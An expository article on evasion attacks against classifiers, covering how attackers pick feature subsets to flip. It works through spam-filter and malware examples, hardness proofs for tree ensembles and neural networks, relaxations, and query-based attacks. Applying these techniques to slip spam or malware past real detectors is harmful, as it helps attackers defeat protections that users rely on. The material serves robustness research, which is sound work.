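# Disjunctive normal form and other relaxations for finding adversarial feature subsets in nonlinear classifiers

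## Choosing which features to change

A classifier labels an input based on its features, such as the words in an email, the system calls a program makes, or the pixels of an image. In an evasion attack, someone changes some of those features after training so that the classifier gives the wrong label. Many attackers can change only a few features, because changing too many would defeat their purpose. A spammer who rewrote every word, for example, would lose the advertisement. These attackers must choose which features to change, and a set of features that causes the wrong label when changed is an adversarial subset.

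If the classifier is linear, meaning that its score is a weighted sum of the features, the attacker can find the best subset by sorting the features. Most modern classifiers are nonlinear, so the effect of changing one feature depends on which others are changed with it. The attacker then has to search among combinations, whose number grows very fast with the number of features. Researchers have used logic, integer programming, continuous optimization and greedy rules for this search, and these methods differ considerably in what we can conclude from a found attack or a failed search.

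### The problem in two versions

Let x be an input with n features, each either 0 or 1, and let f be the classifier's score. The classifier flags x (as spam, say) when f(x) is above zero and passes it otherwise. For a set S of features, let x[S] be the input after the attacker flips every feature in S. If f(x) > 0 and f(x[S]) ≤ 0, then S is an adversarial subset. Its size equals the L0 distance between x and x[S], which is the number of features in which they differ.

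The attacker may want either of two things:

- the smallest S for which f(x[S]) ≤ 0;
- given a budget k, the S of size at most k that makes f(x[S]) as low as possible.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) defines the optimal evasion problem as finding the smallest change that evades the classifier, under any measure of distance. With binary features, the sum of absolute changes and the Euclidean distance both rank attacks exactly as the L0 distance does. The largest single change cannot be used to rank attacks because it is 1 for all of them.

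The budget version suits an attacker who does not know the classifier exactly. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who trains a substitute classifier on similar data and attacks that instead. An input that barely evades the substitute will often fail against the real classifier, so it makes sense to use the whole budget to lower the score as far as possible. A defender can also repeat the attack with increasing budgets to plot how quickly detection declines.

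An exact method for the budget version also solves the smallest-subset version. If it is run with k = 1, then k = 2, and so on, the first budget at which the score reaches zero is the size of the smallest adversarial subset. An inexact method does not guarantee this, because it may fail at k = 2 even when an adversarial subset of that size exists. Some formulations mix the two versions. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) models one attacker who looks for the lowest-cost evasion and gives up if its cost exceeds the budget, and another who trades a lower score against the cost of achieving it.

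When a feature can take many values, as a word in a sentence can, the attacker must choose new values as well as the set S of features to change. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) combines the two choices by defining the value of S as the classifier's output for the attacker's target label under the best available replacements within S. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) first picks k positions by the effect of masking them, then picks new values for those positions. Separating the choices saves a great deal of computation, but a word that matters when masked may have no useful substitute. Binary features don't need the second step, since a flip has only one possible result.

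### Four kinds of attacker

How a feature can be changed depends on the attacker. The least restricted attacker can flip binary features in both directions. In the spam filters that Zhang and colleagues study, each feature is 1 if a given word occurs in the email and 0 otherwise. Misspelling "cheap" as "che4p" changes a 1 to a 0, and adding a word typical of legitimate mail changes a 0 to a 1.

Other attackers can only delete features. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) trains more robust classifiers by assuming an adversary who sets up to K features of each input to zero. The paper is also motivated by features that disappear without an attacker, since camera pixels die and a word like "hurricane" may indicate spam one month and vanish from it the next. When the adversary was allowed to delete 50 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit, it removed the strokes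 that distinguished the digit from the one it was being compared with, and a "five" came out looking much like a "three".

Malware research often assumes that the attacker can only add features, because a malicious program must still work after the edit and adding something harmless is less likely to break it than removing something. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) describes insertion only, where features can change from 0 to 1 but not back, as a common simplifying assumption, and then drops it to give the attacker more options. It also describes a difficulty that affects both additions and removals. If the features record short sequences of system calls, inserting one call changes several features together, so the attacker cannot choose S freely. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved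 Features* (2017) distinguishes more generally between real attackers, who edit a file and must preserve its function, and most mathematical models, which let the attacker edit the feature vector directly and penalize changes instead. A subset that works in such a model may not correspond to any working file.

An attacker may also choose which values reach the classifier without changing any of them. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses American college admissions as its main example. Applicants may submit an SAT score, an ACT score, or both, and a college cannot tell an applicant who took one test from one who took both and hid the worse result. In the formal model, an applicant with n features may report any subset of them, and the rest appear as missing. The model neither penalizes nor limits hiding, so the applicant picks whichever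 of the up to 2ⁿ possible reports gets the best decision.

Suppose each score is either high or low. The college would like to admit someone who reports only a high ACT score. But if it does, an applicant with a low SAT score and a high ACT score will hide the SAT score and get in too. For the probabilities in the paper's example, the most accurate rule that accounts for this behaviour admits only applicants who report a high SAT score, so it rejects honest applicants who took only the ACT and did well. This problem arises only because some applicants didn't take both tests. If every applicant had both scores, the college could reject all incomplete applications and nobody would gain by hiding a score.

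Strategic withholding can greatly reduce the accuracy of standard methods. Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested one that fits a separate logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) to each pattern of available features. They used Australian credit data with four features and removed a fifth of the values at random to imitate unintentional gaps. The method's accuracy was 80.8 percent when applicants reported everything they had and 54.5 percent when they withheld strategically. Guessing would get about half right. Krishnaswamy and colleagues propose what they call truthful classifiers, under which hiding a feature never improves the outcome, so applicants have no reason to search for a good subset. One design is a logistic regression with no negative feature values or weights. It counts a missing feature as zero, so hiding a feature can never raise the applicant's score. Its accuracy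 on the same data was 78.8 percent whether or not applicants were strategic.

### When the score is a weighted sum

For a linear classifier, the attacker can judge each feature on its own. Suppose a spam filter checks for five words. It adds up the weights of the words present, subtracts 1, and flags the email if the result is above zero.

| Feature | Word | Present? | Weight | Fall in score if flipped |
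|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | prize | yes | +6 | 6 |
| 2 | click | yes | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | meeting | no | −5 | 5 |
| 4 | casino | no | +3 | −3 |
| 5 | free | yes | +3 | 3 |

The email scores 6 + 2 + 3 − 1 = 10. An attacker who can both add and remove features sorts the last column and works down from the top. Removing "prize" lowers the score to 4, and adding "meeting" lowers it to −1, so the smallest adversarial subset is {1, 3}. With a budget of three, the most damaging choice is {1, 3, 5}, which lowers the score to −4. Flipping feature 4 would raise the score.

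The other attackers sort the same column after removing the rows for changes they cannot make. An attacker who can only delete features is limited to 1, 2 and 5. Removing "prize" and "free" leaves a score of 1, so this attacker must delete all three. For an attacker who can only add features, the only useful change is adding "meeting". That leaves a score of 5, so no budget is large enough to evade the classifier.

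The proof that sorting is optimal takes a few lines. Let d(j) be the fall in score from flipping feature j alone. In a linear classifier the falls add up:

f(x[S]) = f(x) − (the sum of d(j) over all j in S).

If S leaves out a feature with a larger d(j) than one it contains, swapping the two lowers the score further. The best set of size at most k therefore consists of the k features with the largest positive d(j), or all the positive ones if there are fewer than k. Since this holds for every k, the smallest k that brings the score to zero gives the smallest adversarial subset. The method only requires computing d(j) for each feature and sorting, provided that all changes count equally toward the limit. If some changes count more than others, even the linear problem is hard.

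The same reasoning explains an exception in the withholding experiments. Using all the features, Krishnaswamy and colleagues could not simulate strategic applicants against most standard classifiers, because there were too many combinations to try. The exception was a logistic regression that replaces each missing value with an average. Hiding a feature from this classifier shifts the weighted sum by the same amount whatever else the applicant hides, so the applicant can decide on each feature separately.

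Sorting handles one input at a time, and the features it selects generally vary between inputs, as *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) notes for Android malware. Globerson and Roweis also considered an adversary who must delete the same K features from every example in a data set. The classifier is still linear, but the adversary now tries to maximize a sum of losses, one per example, and each loss is zero until its example comes close to the wrong side of the decision boundary. The effect of a deletion therefore depends on how close earlier deletions have pushed each example to the boundary. Globerson and Roweis found no efficient way to solve this version and could only enumerate the possible sets of K features, which is practical when K is small.

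### A four-feature example in which sorting fails

In nonlinear classifiers, the score itself has this kind of dependence. A small example shows how this affects the sorting rule. A classifier flags the input 0000, which has four binary features, and the attacker needs at least 3 points to evade it. Flipping feature 4 gains 1 point. Flipping at least two of features 1, 2 and 3 gains 3 points, but flipping only one of them gains nothing.

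Two small decision trees are enough to express this, so the example is a miniature tree ensemble, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many trees. In the definition that Kantchelian and colleagues use, every internal node of a tree tests one feature, the tests lead the input to one leaf in each tree, and the score is the sum of the numbers at those leaves. Here the leaves hold the attacker's points:

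```
Tree A                          Tree B
feature 1 on?                   feature 4 on?
  yes: feature 2 on?              yes: 1
         yes: 3                   no:  0
         no:  feature 3 on?
                yes: 3
                no:  0
  no:  feature 2 on?
         yes: feature 3 on?
                yes: 3
                no:  0
         no:  0
```

The score is f = 3 − A − B. (Swapping the 3s and 0s in tree A and changing the 1 in tree B to −1 makes f a plain sum of leaf values.) Four features give sixteen subsets, few enough to check by hand.

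| Flipped features | Subsets of this kind | Points | Evades? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | no |
| one of 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 | no |
| 4 alone | 1 | 1 | no |
| one of 1, 2, 3, plus 4 | 3 | 1 | no |
| two of 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| two of 1, 2, 3, plus 4 | 3 | 4 | yes |
| all four | 1 | 4 | yes |

No single flip gains more than 1 point, but three pairs of flips gain 3 points each, so the best attack changes two features. These can be features 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. A list of alternatives like this is a formula in disjunctive normal form.

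The sorting rule ranks feature 4 first, because flipping it alone gains 1 point and flipping any other feature alone gains nothing. With a budget of two flips, the rule picks feature 4 and any one of the others, gains only 1 point, and fails. Feature 4 belongs to none of the smallest attacks. With a budget of three, the rule succeeds, but only because any two of the remaining features happen to work together, and it uses one more flip than necessary.

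A better ranking of the single flips would not help. Suppose a second classifier gives the 3 points only when features 2 and 3 are both on. Its single-flip values are also 0, 0, 0 and 1, but {1, 2} evades only the original classifier, so the attacker cannot decide from these values whether to use it. The attacker has to test combinations or look inside the classifier. Testing is easy with sixteen subsets, but the spam filter of Zhang and colleagues had 500 features, already reduced from more than 20,000. That filter was linear. With a nonlinear filter of the same size, testing every set of exactly five words would take about 255 billion evaluations for a single email.

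The example also shows how the two versions of the problem differ. The search for the smallest subset ends at a pair such as {1, 2}. An attacker with a budget of three who wants the lowest possible score adds feature 4 to the pair, for 4 points, even though the pair alone already evades the classifier.

### Relaxation and restriction

When the exact search is too slow, one can solve an easier problem instead. This can be a restriction, which searches only some of the original solutions, or a relaxation, which in the strict sense allows more solutions than the original. *Elements of Large-Scale Mathematical Programming* (Geoffrion, 1969) treats these as complementary strategies. Solving a series of progressively looser restrictions produces usable solutions that never get worse, while progressively tighter relaxations give bounds on the true optimum. If a relaxed solution satisfies every condition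 of the original problem, it is optimal there too.

In the four-feature example, suppose the attacker uses a restriction and searches only subsets that contain feature 4. This search finds {1, 2, 4}, which is a real attack and shows that the smallest attack has at most three features, although a smaller one exists. If the attacker instead searches only subsets of {1, 4}, the search finds no attack, but this doesn't show that the classifier is safe.

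A relaxation never gives the attacker fewer points than the true score. One option is to grant 3 points as soon as any one of features 1, 2 and 3 flips. Every real attack still succeeds under this rule, but so do some that would fail in reality, such as {1}. The smallest relaxed solution has size 1, which proves only that an attack needs at least one flip. A better relaxation grants 1.5 points for each of features 1, 2 and 3, and 1 point for feature 4 as before. Zero, one, two or three flips among the first three features then earn 0, 1.5, 3 or 4.5 points, never less than the true 0, 0, 3 and 3. This relaxed score is linear, so sorting the features by their points is enough to find its smallest solution. One flip earns at most 1.5 points, which is too few, while two flips can earn 3, so any attack needs at least two features. Since {1, 2} works under the true score, the smallest attack has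 exactly two features, and we can establish this without checking all sixteen subsets.

Defenders use relaxations because if a relaxed attacker cannot succeed within the budget, no real one can. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) computes guarantees about how many predictions stay correct under attack by solving a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Letting those variables take fractional values makes the program easier to solve and gives a weaker but still valid guarantee. Sometimes the relaxation loses nothing, as when Globerson and Roweis let their adversary delete fractions of features. Because the contributions to a linear score add up, some optimal choice always deletes whole features.

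Attack papers use the word "relaxation" more loosely. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) splits the input space into polyhedra on which the label is constant, and its exact attack searches every polyhedron with a different label. For large models it uses "a relaxation that considers only a subset of polyhedra". In Geoffrion's terms this is a restriction. Any adversarial input it finds is real, but a closer one may lie in a polyhedron that the search skipped, so treating the distance found as a lower bound could overestimate how robust the classifier is.

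Other attacks start with a true relaxation, then convert its solution into a valid set of changes. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) considers an attacker who chooses which links of a graph to add or remove. The method replaces each yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1 and improves those numbers by gradient descent. It then treats them as probabilities, draws several yes-or-no vectors at random and keeps the best one within the budget. That vector is a valid set of changes, so one can check its effect directly. The fractional solution does not bound the effect of the best possible attack, because the loss of a neural network is not convex and gradient descent may stop well short of the relaxed optimum.

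*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) likewise replaces whole feature flips with a continuous budget, which enlarges the set of permitted changes, as a relaxation should. But it also substitutes linear units for the network's nonlinear ones to make the objective tractable. The optimum of the simplified problem is an upper limit on the damage an attacker could do to the real network only if the linear version never understates that damage.

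## Why exact search is hard for nonlinear classifiers

An image with 784 pixels contains about 2 × 10⁵¹ different sets of 28 pixels, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 7 × 10³⁴ years. That rules out trying every subset, but the best one may still be easy to find. For a linear classifier on the same images, sorting the pixels finds it almost immediately. Proving that the search is hard for a nonlinear classifier requires showing that no such shortcut exists.

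Nobody can prove outright that exact search is hard for nonlinear classifiers, but there is strong indirect evidence. The evidence concerns NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, that is, in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Deciding whether an input has an adversarial subset of at most k features is in NP, because one can check a proposed subset by flipping its features and running the classifier. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

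Proofs of NP-completeness usually use a reduction. For classifiers, the reduction translates each case of a known NP-complete problem into a classifier and an input, so that an attack exists exactly when the original case has a solution. A fast method for attacking every such classifier would then solve the original problem quickly too.

### From a logical formula to a tree ensemble

For tree ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues start from a problem called 3-SAT. It concerns formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which are ANDs of clauses, each clause being an OR of simple conditions, here three. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Take this formula with two clauses:

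(x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃) AND (NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂ OR x₄)

Each variable becomes a binary feature and each clause becomes a small tree. The tree tests the variables of its clause one after another and stops as soon as one of them makes the clause true. Only one path, on which all three conditions fail, leads to the leaf for a false clause. That leaf adds the number of clauses to the score, here 2, and every other leaf subtracts 1. (Kantchelian and colleagues use the opposite signs. With the signs chosen here, the attacker needs a score of zero or less, as before.)

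```
Tree for clause 1                Tree for clause 2
feature 1 on?                    feature 1 on?
  yes: −1                          no:  −1
  no:  feature 2 on?               yes: feature 2 on?
         yes: −1                          no:  −1
         no:  feature 3 on?               yes: feature 4 on?
                yes: −1                          yes: −1
                no:  +2                          no:  +2
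```

The score is −2 if both clauses are true and 2 − 1 = 1 if one is false. With m clauses, a single false clause keeps the score at m − (m − 1) = 1 or higher, so the classifier passes exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula.

The input 0000 makes the first clause false, so the classifier flags it with a score of 1. Flipping either feature 1 or feature 2 alone makes both clauses true and evades the classifier. But flipping both makes the second clause false and returns the score to 1, unless the attacker also flips feature 4. Two attacks that work separately can therefore fail when combined. In a formula with thousands of clauses, a flip that makes one clause true may make many others false. Translating a formula into a tree ensemble takes only three tests per clause, so a fast method for attacking every tree ensemble would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

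This construction does not use a budget, so even an attacker who may flip every feature cannot, in general, quickly decide whether an attack exists. The problem is therefore hard however one measures the size of a change.

In *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) extend the result to random forests, boosted trees, decision lists and two kinds of neural network. Their proof also gives the attack a fixed starting point, the input with every feature on. They add a variable to the formula and a clause requiring at least one variable to be off. The starting input violates this clause, so the classifier is certain to flag it. Any solution of the original formula still works if the added variable is off.

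Random forests need a small adjustment because each tree has one vote, so no leaf can outweigh the rest. One solution is to add m − 1 trees that always vote to flag the input. The input then passes only if all m clause trees vote to pass it.

Audemard and colleagues also prove hardness for classifiers written in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of terms that are each an AND of conditions. If the formula describes the flagged inputs, the attacker must make every term false at once, which is equivalent to satisfying a CNF formula. If it describes the inputs that pass, the problem is easy, because the attacker can count the flips each term requires. The difficult part is then obtaining the list of terms, which may be exponentially long.

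### From a graph to a neural network

The budget can also be the only source of difficulty. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a reduction from vertex cover, the problem of choosing at most k vertices of a graph so that every edge has at least one chosen endpoint. Each vertex becomes a feature that starts at 0, and flipping the feature means choosing the vertex. The classifier should pass an input exactly when the chosen vertices cover every edge, which is a CNF formula with one clause (xᵤ OR xᵥ) for each edge between vertices u and v.

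Barceló and colleagues then show that a multilayer perceptron can compute any such formula. This is a neural network whose internal units each take a weighted sum of their inputs and replace negative results with zero. One unit computing max(0, 1 − x) acts as NOT, and one that adds up n inputs and subtracts n − 1 acts as AND. Combinations of these two give OR. For vertex cover, a simpler network with one hidden layer is enough:

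f(x) = the sum of max(0, 1 − xᵤ − xᵥ) over all edges (u, v).

Each term is 1 if the attacker has chosen neither end of its edge and 0 otherwise, so f counts the uncovered edges. The attacker evades the classifier when f reaches zero, so the adversarial subsets are exactly the vertex covers.

For a triangle with vertices 1, 2 and 3, the score starts at 3. Choosing vertex 1 covers two edges and leaves a score of 1, while choosing any two vertices brings it to 0. The smallest attacks are therefore {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, the same pairs as in the earlier four-feature example, where tree A was a vertex cover problem on a triangle.

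Flipping every feature is enough to attack this network, so the hard part is finding the smallest attack. Every useful flip turns a 0 into a 1, so the problem is just as hard for an attacker who can only add features. Swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 gives the same result for an attacker who can only delete them. For binary features, max(0, 1 − xᵤ − xᵥ) equals (1 − xᵤ)(1 − xᵥ), so the problem is NP-hard even when the classifier's score is quadratic.

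A small budget k makes exact search easier, but testing every set of k out of n features still takes roughly nᵏ evaluations, which quickly becomes impractical when n is large. Vertex cover can be solved faster by picking any uncovered edge, trying each of its two ends in turn, and repeating. The total time is about 2ᵏ times the size of the graph, or about a thousand times its size when k = 10.

Barceló and colleagues give evidence that no such method exists for neural networks in general. They use a hierarchy of complexity classes designed for problems with a small parameter such as k. For networks whose weights have few digits, they show that finding a small attack on a network with 3t + 3 layers is at least as hard as any problem at level t of the hierarchy. If the levels are distinct, as researchers generally assume, attacking networks with 36 layers is strictly harder than attacking networks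 with six.

### Classifiers that remain easy to attack

Not every nonlinear classifier is hard to attack. Barceló and colleagues compare three kinds of classifier on the problem of deciding whether flipping at most k binary features can change the label.

| Classifier | Complexity | Method or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (a linear classifier) | Polynomial, in fact linear time | Sort the features by how much each flip helps |
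| Free binary decision diagram | Polynomial, in fact linear time | Compute the cheapest path from the leaves upward |
| Multilayer perceptron | NP-complete | Vertex cover reduces to it |

A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree except that branches may merge again, and no path tests the same feature twice. Ordinary decision trees are a special case. The method gives each leaf a value of 0 if it has the label the attacker wants and infinity otherwise, then works upward. At each test, the attacker can follow the branch that matches the input, which adds nothing to the value from below, or flip the feature and take the other branch, which adds 1. The test gets the smaller of the two totals. The value at the top is the size of the smallest attack. For tree A in the four-feature example, starting from 0000 and aiming for 3 points, the result is 2, and three different paths achieve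 it.

This works because a flip made on a path cannot affect any other test on that path. In an ensemble, one set of flips has to work for all the trees together. In the clause trees above, for example, turning feature 1 on takes the first tree straight to a leaf, but the second tree goes straight to a leaf only if feature 1 is off. The single-tree method would apply if the ensemble were merged into one tree, but that tree can be exponentially larger than the ensemble. A polynomial-time method for merging any ensemble into one tree would also make 3-SAT solvable in polynomial time.

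### Linear classifiers with hidden weights

The result for perceptrons seems to conflict with Li and Vorobeychik's statement that evading linear classifiers is NP-hard when features are binary. They cite *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), but its theorem is narrower and concerns an attacker with much less information.

Lowd and Meek's attacker doesn't know the classifier's weights. They have one email that the filter flags and one that it passes, and they can submit other emails and see how the filter labels them. Each change to the attacker's ideal email, the one they would most like to send, has a cost. Costs may differ between features, although much of the analysis for binary features sets them all to 1.

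Lowd and Meek prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given feature can ever matter, meaning whether any input's label changes when that feature alone flips. They reduce from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to exactly t. Each number becomes the weight of one feature, and the filter flags an email when the weights of its features add up to more than t. One extra feature has a weight between 0 and 1, say 0.5.

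Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8. If t = 11, an email with the features worth 3 and 8 adds up to 11 and just passes, and the additional feature puts it over the threshold. If t = 10, no combination adds up to 10, so the additional feature never changes a label. Deciding whether the additional feature can ever change a label therefore solves the subset sum problem.

The proof doesn't conflict with the sorting rule, because it involves neither costs nor a search for the minimum-cost attack. In their experiments, Lowd and Meek computed the optimal attacks by ranking the features by weight, which they could do because they had trained the filters.

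Unequal costs, however, make the problem hard even when the attacker knows every weight, because it becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Suppose the score must fall by 10. One change lowers it by 7 at a cost of 4, and two others each lower it by 5 at a cost of 3. The first change gives the largest fall per unit of cost, but any attack that includes it costs at least 7, while the other two together cost 6. This hardness is relatively mild, because if the costs are small whole numbers, one can solve the problem easily by building a table of the largest fall achievable for each total cost.

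### Getting within a factor of two

When the weights are hidden and every change costs 1, Lowd and Meek's algorithm finds an attack with at most twice as many changes as necessary, using a polynomial number of queries. It starts from the email that passes, treats it as the ideal email with some set of changes, and repeats two steps as long as the result still passes:

- undo any single change;
- replace any two changes with one other change.

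The five-word filter from the linear example shows why the second step is needed. Suppose the attacker starts with the changes {1, 2, 3, 5} and first restores "prize". The other three changes lower the score by exactly 10, so the email still passes, but undoing any of them would make it fail. Replacing the changes to "click" and "free" with the change to "prize" gives {1, 3}, the best attack.

The factor of two follows by contradiction. Suppose the algorithm stops with a set of changes Y that is more than twice as large as some other successful attack. Set aside any changes the two share. Let m be the number of changes left in the smaller attack, and let D be the fall in score that the remaining changes must provide. Without its weakest remaining change, Y provides less than D, since otherwise the algorithm would have undone that change. This still leaves at least 2m changes in Y, so if they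 are grouped into pairs, some pair contributes less than D/m. The smaller attack reaches D with m changes, so at least one of them contributes D/m or more. The algorithm could have replaced the pair with that change, so it would not have stopped.

Lowd and Meek tested an optimized version of the algorithm on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker could change words from a 23,000-word dictionary or from one of two 1,000-word lists. For every filter and word list, the median attack cost was at most 17 percent above the optimum, and no attack exceeded the optimum by more than 50 percent. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, which would be a lot of test emails for a real spammer to send. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the label, which were 16 percent of runs against one filter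 and 28 percent against the other.

### Several linear classifiers combined

When the classifier is nonlinear, an attacker who sees only labels may need exponentially many queries, however much computing power they have. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier that flags all but two inputs. Suppose the attacker knows one of the two, which differs from the ideal email in all n features, and wants to find the other, which differs in fewer. Each query that returns "flagged" rules out only the input queried, so in the worst case the attacker has to try nearly all 2ⁿ inputs.

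Stevens and Lowd (2013), in *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers*, studied filters built from several linear detectors, and a few very simple detectors are enough to reproduce the example. Suppose a filter has three features and flags an email if any of three detectors fires. One fires when x₁ > x₂, one when x₂ > x₃ and one when x₃ > x₁, so only 000 and 111 pass. The same pattern can make any two inputs the only ones that pass. Detectors like these link the features in which the two inputs differ, with 0 and 1 exchanged where necessary, and each remaining feature gets a detector that fires if it differs from the value the two inputs share. With n features, at most n detectors can therefore hide an attack that requires few changes, wherever it lies.

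Against such filters, an attacker cannot feasibly guarantee even a factor of two. To be sure that an attack with n changes is within twice the optimum, they must rule out every input that differs from the ideal email in fewer than n/2 features, which is roughly half of all inputs.

The problem is much easier if no two detectors share a feature. Each change then affects only one detector, so the argument for the factor of two applies to each detector separately. When Lowd and Meek's algorithm stops, it has made at most twice as many changes as necessary for each detector, and therefore at most twice as many in total. The attacker doesn't need to know which features belong to which detector.

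The difficulty also depends on how the filter combines its detectors. If it flags an email only when all of them fire, the attacker has to defeat just one. An attacker who knows the weights can sort the features for each detector and choose the smallest set of changes that defeats one. If any single detector can flag an email, the attacker has to defeat them all, which is NP-hard even with known weights. Vertex cover is a special case, with one linear detector per edge (u, v) that fires when 1 − xᵤ − xᵥ > 0. Perdomo and Singer (2019) study a related problem in which the defender has several classifiers to choose from, and illustrate why the attacker may need to choose changes at random.

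### Choosing a robust classifier

Training a classifier to be robust may be harder than attacking one. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compare the two problems for neural networks. The attacker needs one permitted change that alters the label, and can confirm that it works by running the classifier once. The defender needs parameters for which no such change exists, and confirming this requires ruling out every attack, which is as hard as proving that a formula has no solution.

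Marro and Lombardi prove that finding robust parameters is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that would be in NP if an algorithm could solve any NP problem in a single step. Most researchers believe this class is strictly larger than NP. If so, even an attack program that instantly found an adversarial example whenever one existed would not make robust training easy in general.

The proof uses a formula with two groups of variables, one set by the network's parameters and the other by its input. In the formula (θ₁ OR x₁) AND (θ₂ OR NOT x₁), for example, θ₁ and θ₂ are parameters and x₁ is an input. If both parameters are 1, the formula is true for every input and the classifier is robust. If only θ₁ is 1, the label depends on x₁, so an attacker can change the label by changing x₁. With many variables, the defender must find parameter values that make the formula true for every input.

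The theorem requires robustness for just one input and does not require accuracy, but it does restrict the parameter values. Without some restriction, the problem would often be trivial, because a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust.

A defender can avoid this problem by checking inputs as they arrive. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack method runs an attack on each input and rejects the input if its label can change within a chosen distance. If an attacker has changed a legitimate input's label by moving it no more than that distance, the original is still within range and has a different label, so the check will find it. An exact check is NP-hard for each input, but defeating it with larger changes is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so here the attacker has the harder problem. The method also rejects legitimate inputs that lie near the decision boundary.

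### Does worst-case hardness matter for trained models?

All these reductions use classifiers constructed for the proof. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a tree ensemble that encodes a difficult 3-SAT formula, so real models could be much easier to attack. Kantchelian and colleagues raise this possibility directly after their proof, and their exact solver ran in acceptable time on common trained ensembles.

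Marro and Lombardi tested how close quick attacks come to the optimum. They ran seven attacks on about 2,300 images each from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and kept the closest adversarial image that any attack found. They used an exact solver to find the minimum distance, measured by the largest change to any pixel value, not the number of pixels changed. The networks were small, with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. On average, the closest image from the quick attacks was only 2 to 5 percent farther from the original than the minimum.

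Proving the minimum took far more computation than running the quick attacks. The quick attacks ran in about eight hours on a desktop computer, with settings that required less computation, while the full study with the exact solver used about 45,000 core-hours. The solver still failed to establish the optimum for about 12 percent of the MNIST examples and 16 percent of the CIFAR-10 examples. The comparison leaves out these examples, so the quick attacks may do worse on the hardest cases.

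The objection therefore seems largely right about attackers. They rarely need the smallest possible change, and both this experiment and Lowd and Meek's work on spam filters suggest that they can often find nearly optimal attacks. NP-hardness is therefore not reliable protection. A defender who wants attacks to be hard in typical cases probably has to design for that deliberately. Marro and Lombardi cite a 2020 design by Garg and colleagues in which each input must carry a valid cryptographic signature, which an attacker with limited computing power cannot forge.

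The objection is weaker for defenders, who need to show that no attack exists. Marro and Lombardi argue that the gap between attack and defence also appears in practice, and point to the many published defences that later attacks have broken. But they also note that attackers have other advantages, since they can query the finished model and work on one input at a time, while defenders have to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy. Defences might well fail for these reasons even if the two problems were equally hard.

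## Writing all successful attacks in disjunctive normal form

Writing all successful attacks as a formula in disjunctive normal form gives an attacker a list of every way to evade the classifier. The attacker can then find the smallest attack in a single pass through the formula, but the formula can be very long.

### Reading an attack off the formula

A literal is a condition on one feature. With binary features, the literal x₁ means that feature 1 is on, and NOT x₁ means that it is off. A DNF formula is an OR of terms, where each term is an AND of literals. A CNF formula is an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of literals.

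In the four-feature example, an input evades the classifier if at least two of the first three features are on. In DNF, this condition is

(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₁ AND x₃) OR (x₂ AND x₃).

Feature 4 does not appear because its single point never changes the label. The same condition in CNF is (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₁ OR x₃) AND (x₂ OR x₃), since at least two of the three features are on exactly when every pair includes one that is on.

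Making a term true takes one flip for each of its literals that the input violates. From 0000, each of the three terms takes two flips, so each gives a smallest attack. From 0010, the first term still takes two flips, but the other two take one, so the attacker should flip feature 1 or feature 2. Once the attacker has chosen a term, the features no longer interact, because the attacker can fix each violated literal separately and leave all other features unchanged.

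The same method works when some flips cost more than others. If flipping feature 1 costs 5 and every other flip costs 1, the lowest-cost term from 0000 is (x₂ AND x₃). Unequal costs made the attack NP-hard even for a linear classifier, but here the attacker only has to add up the costs of the flips each term requires. An attacker who can only add features skips any term that requires turning one off.

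This DNF records only labels, so it doesn't help an attacker who wants the lowest possible score within a budget. That attacker needs a list of regions, each with its score. In the example, the region (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₄) has a score of −1 and is three flips from 0000.

Some classifiers are already in DNF. In *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets*, Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues (2021) train classifiers made of unordered if-then rules. In their example, a friend turns down a date if television is good or if it is a weekday. These two rules form a DNF with two one-literal terms. The friend accepts if television is bad and it is the weekend, which is a single term with two literals.

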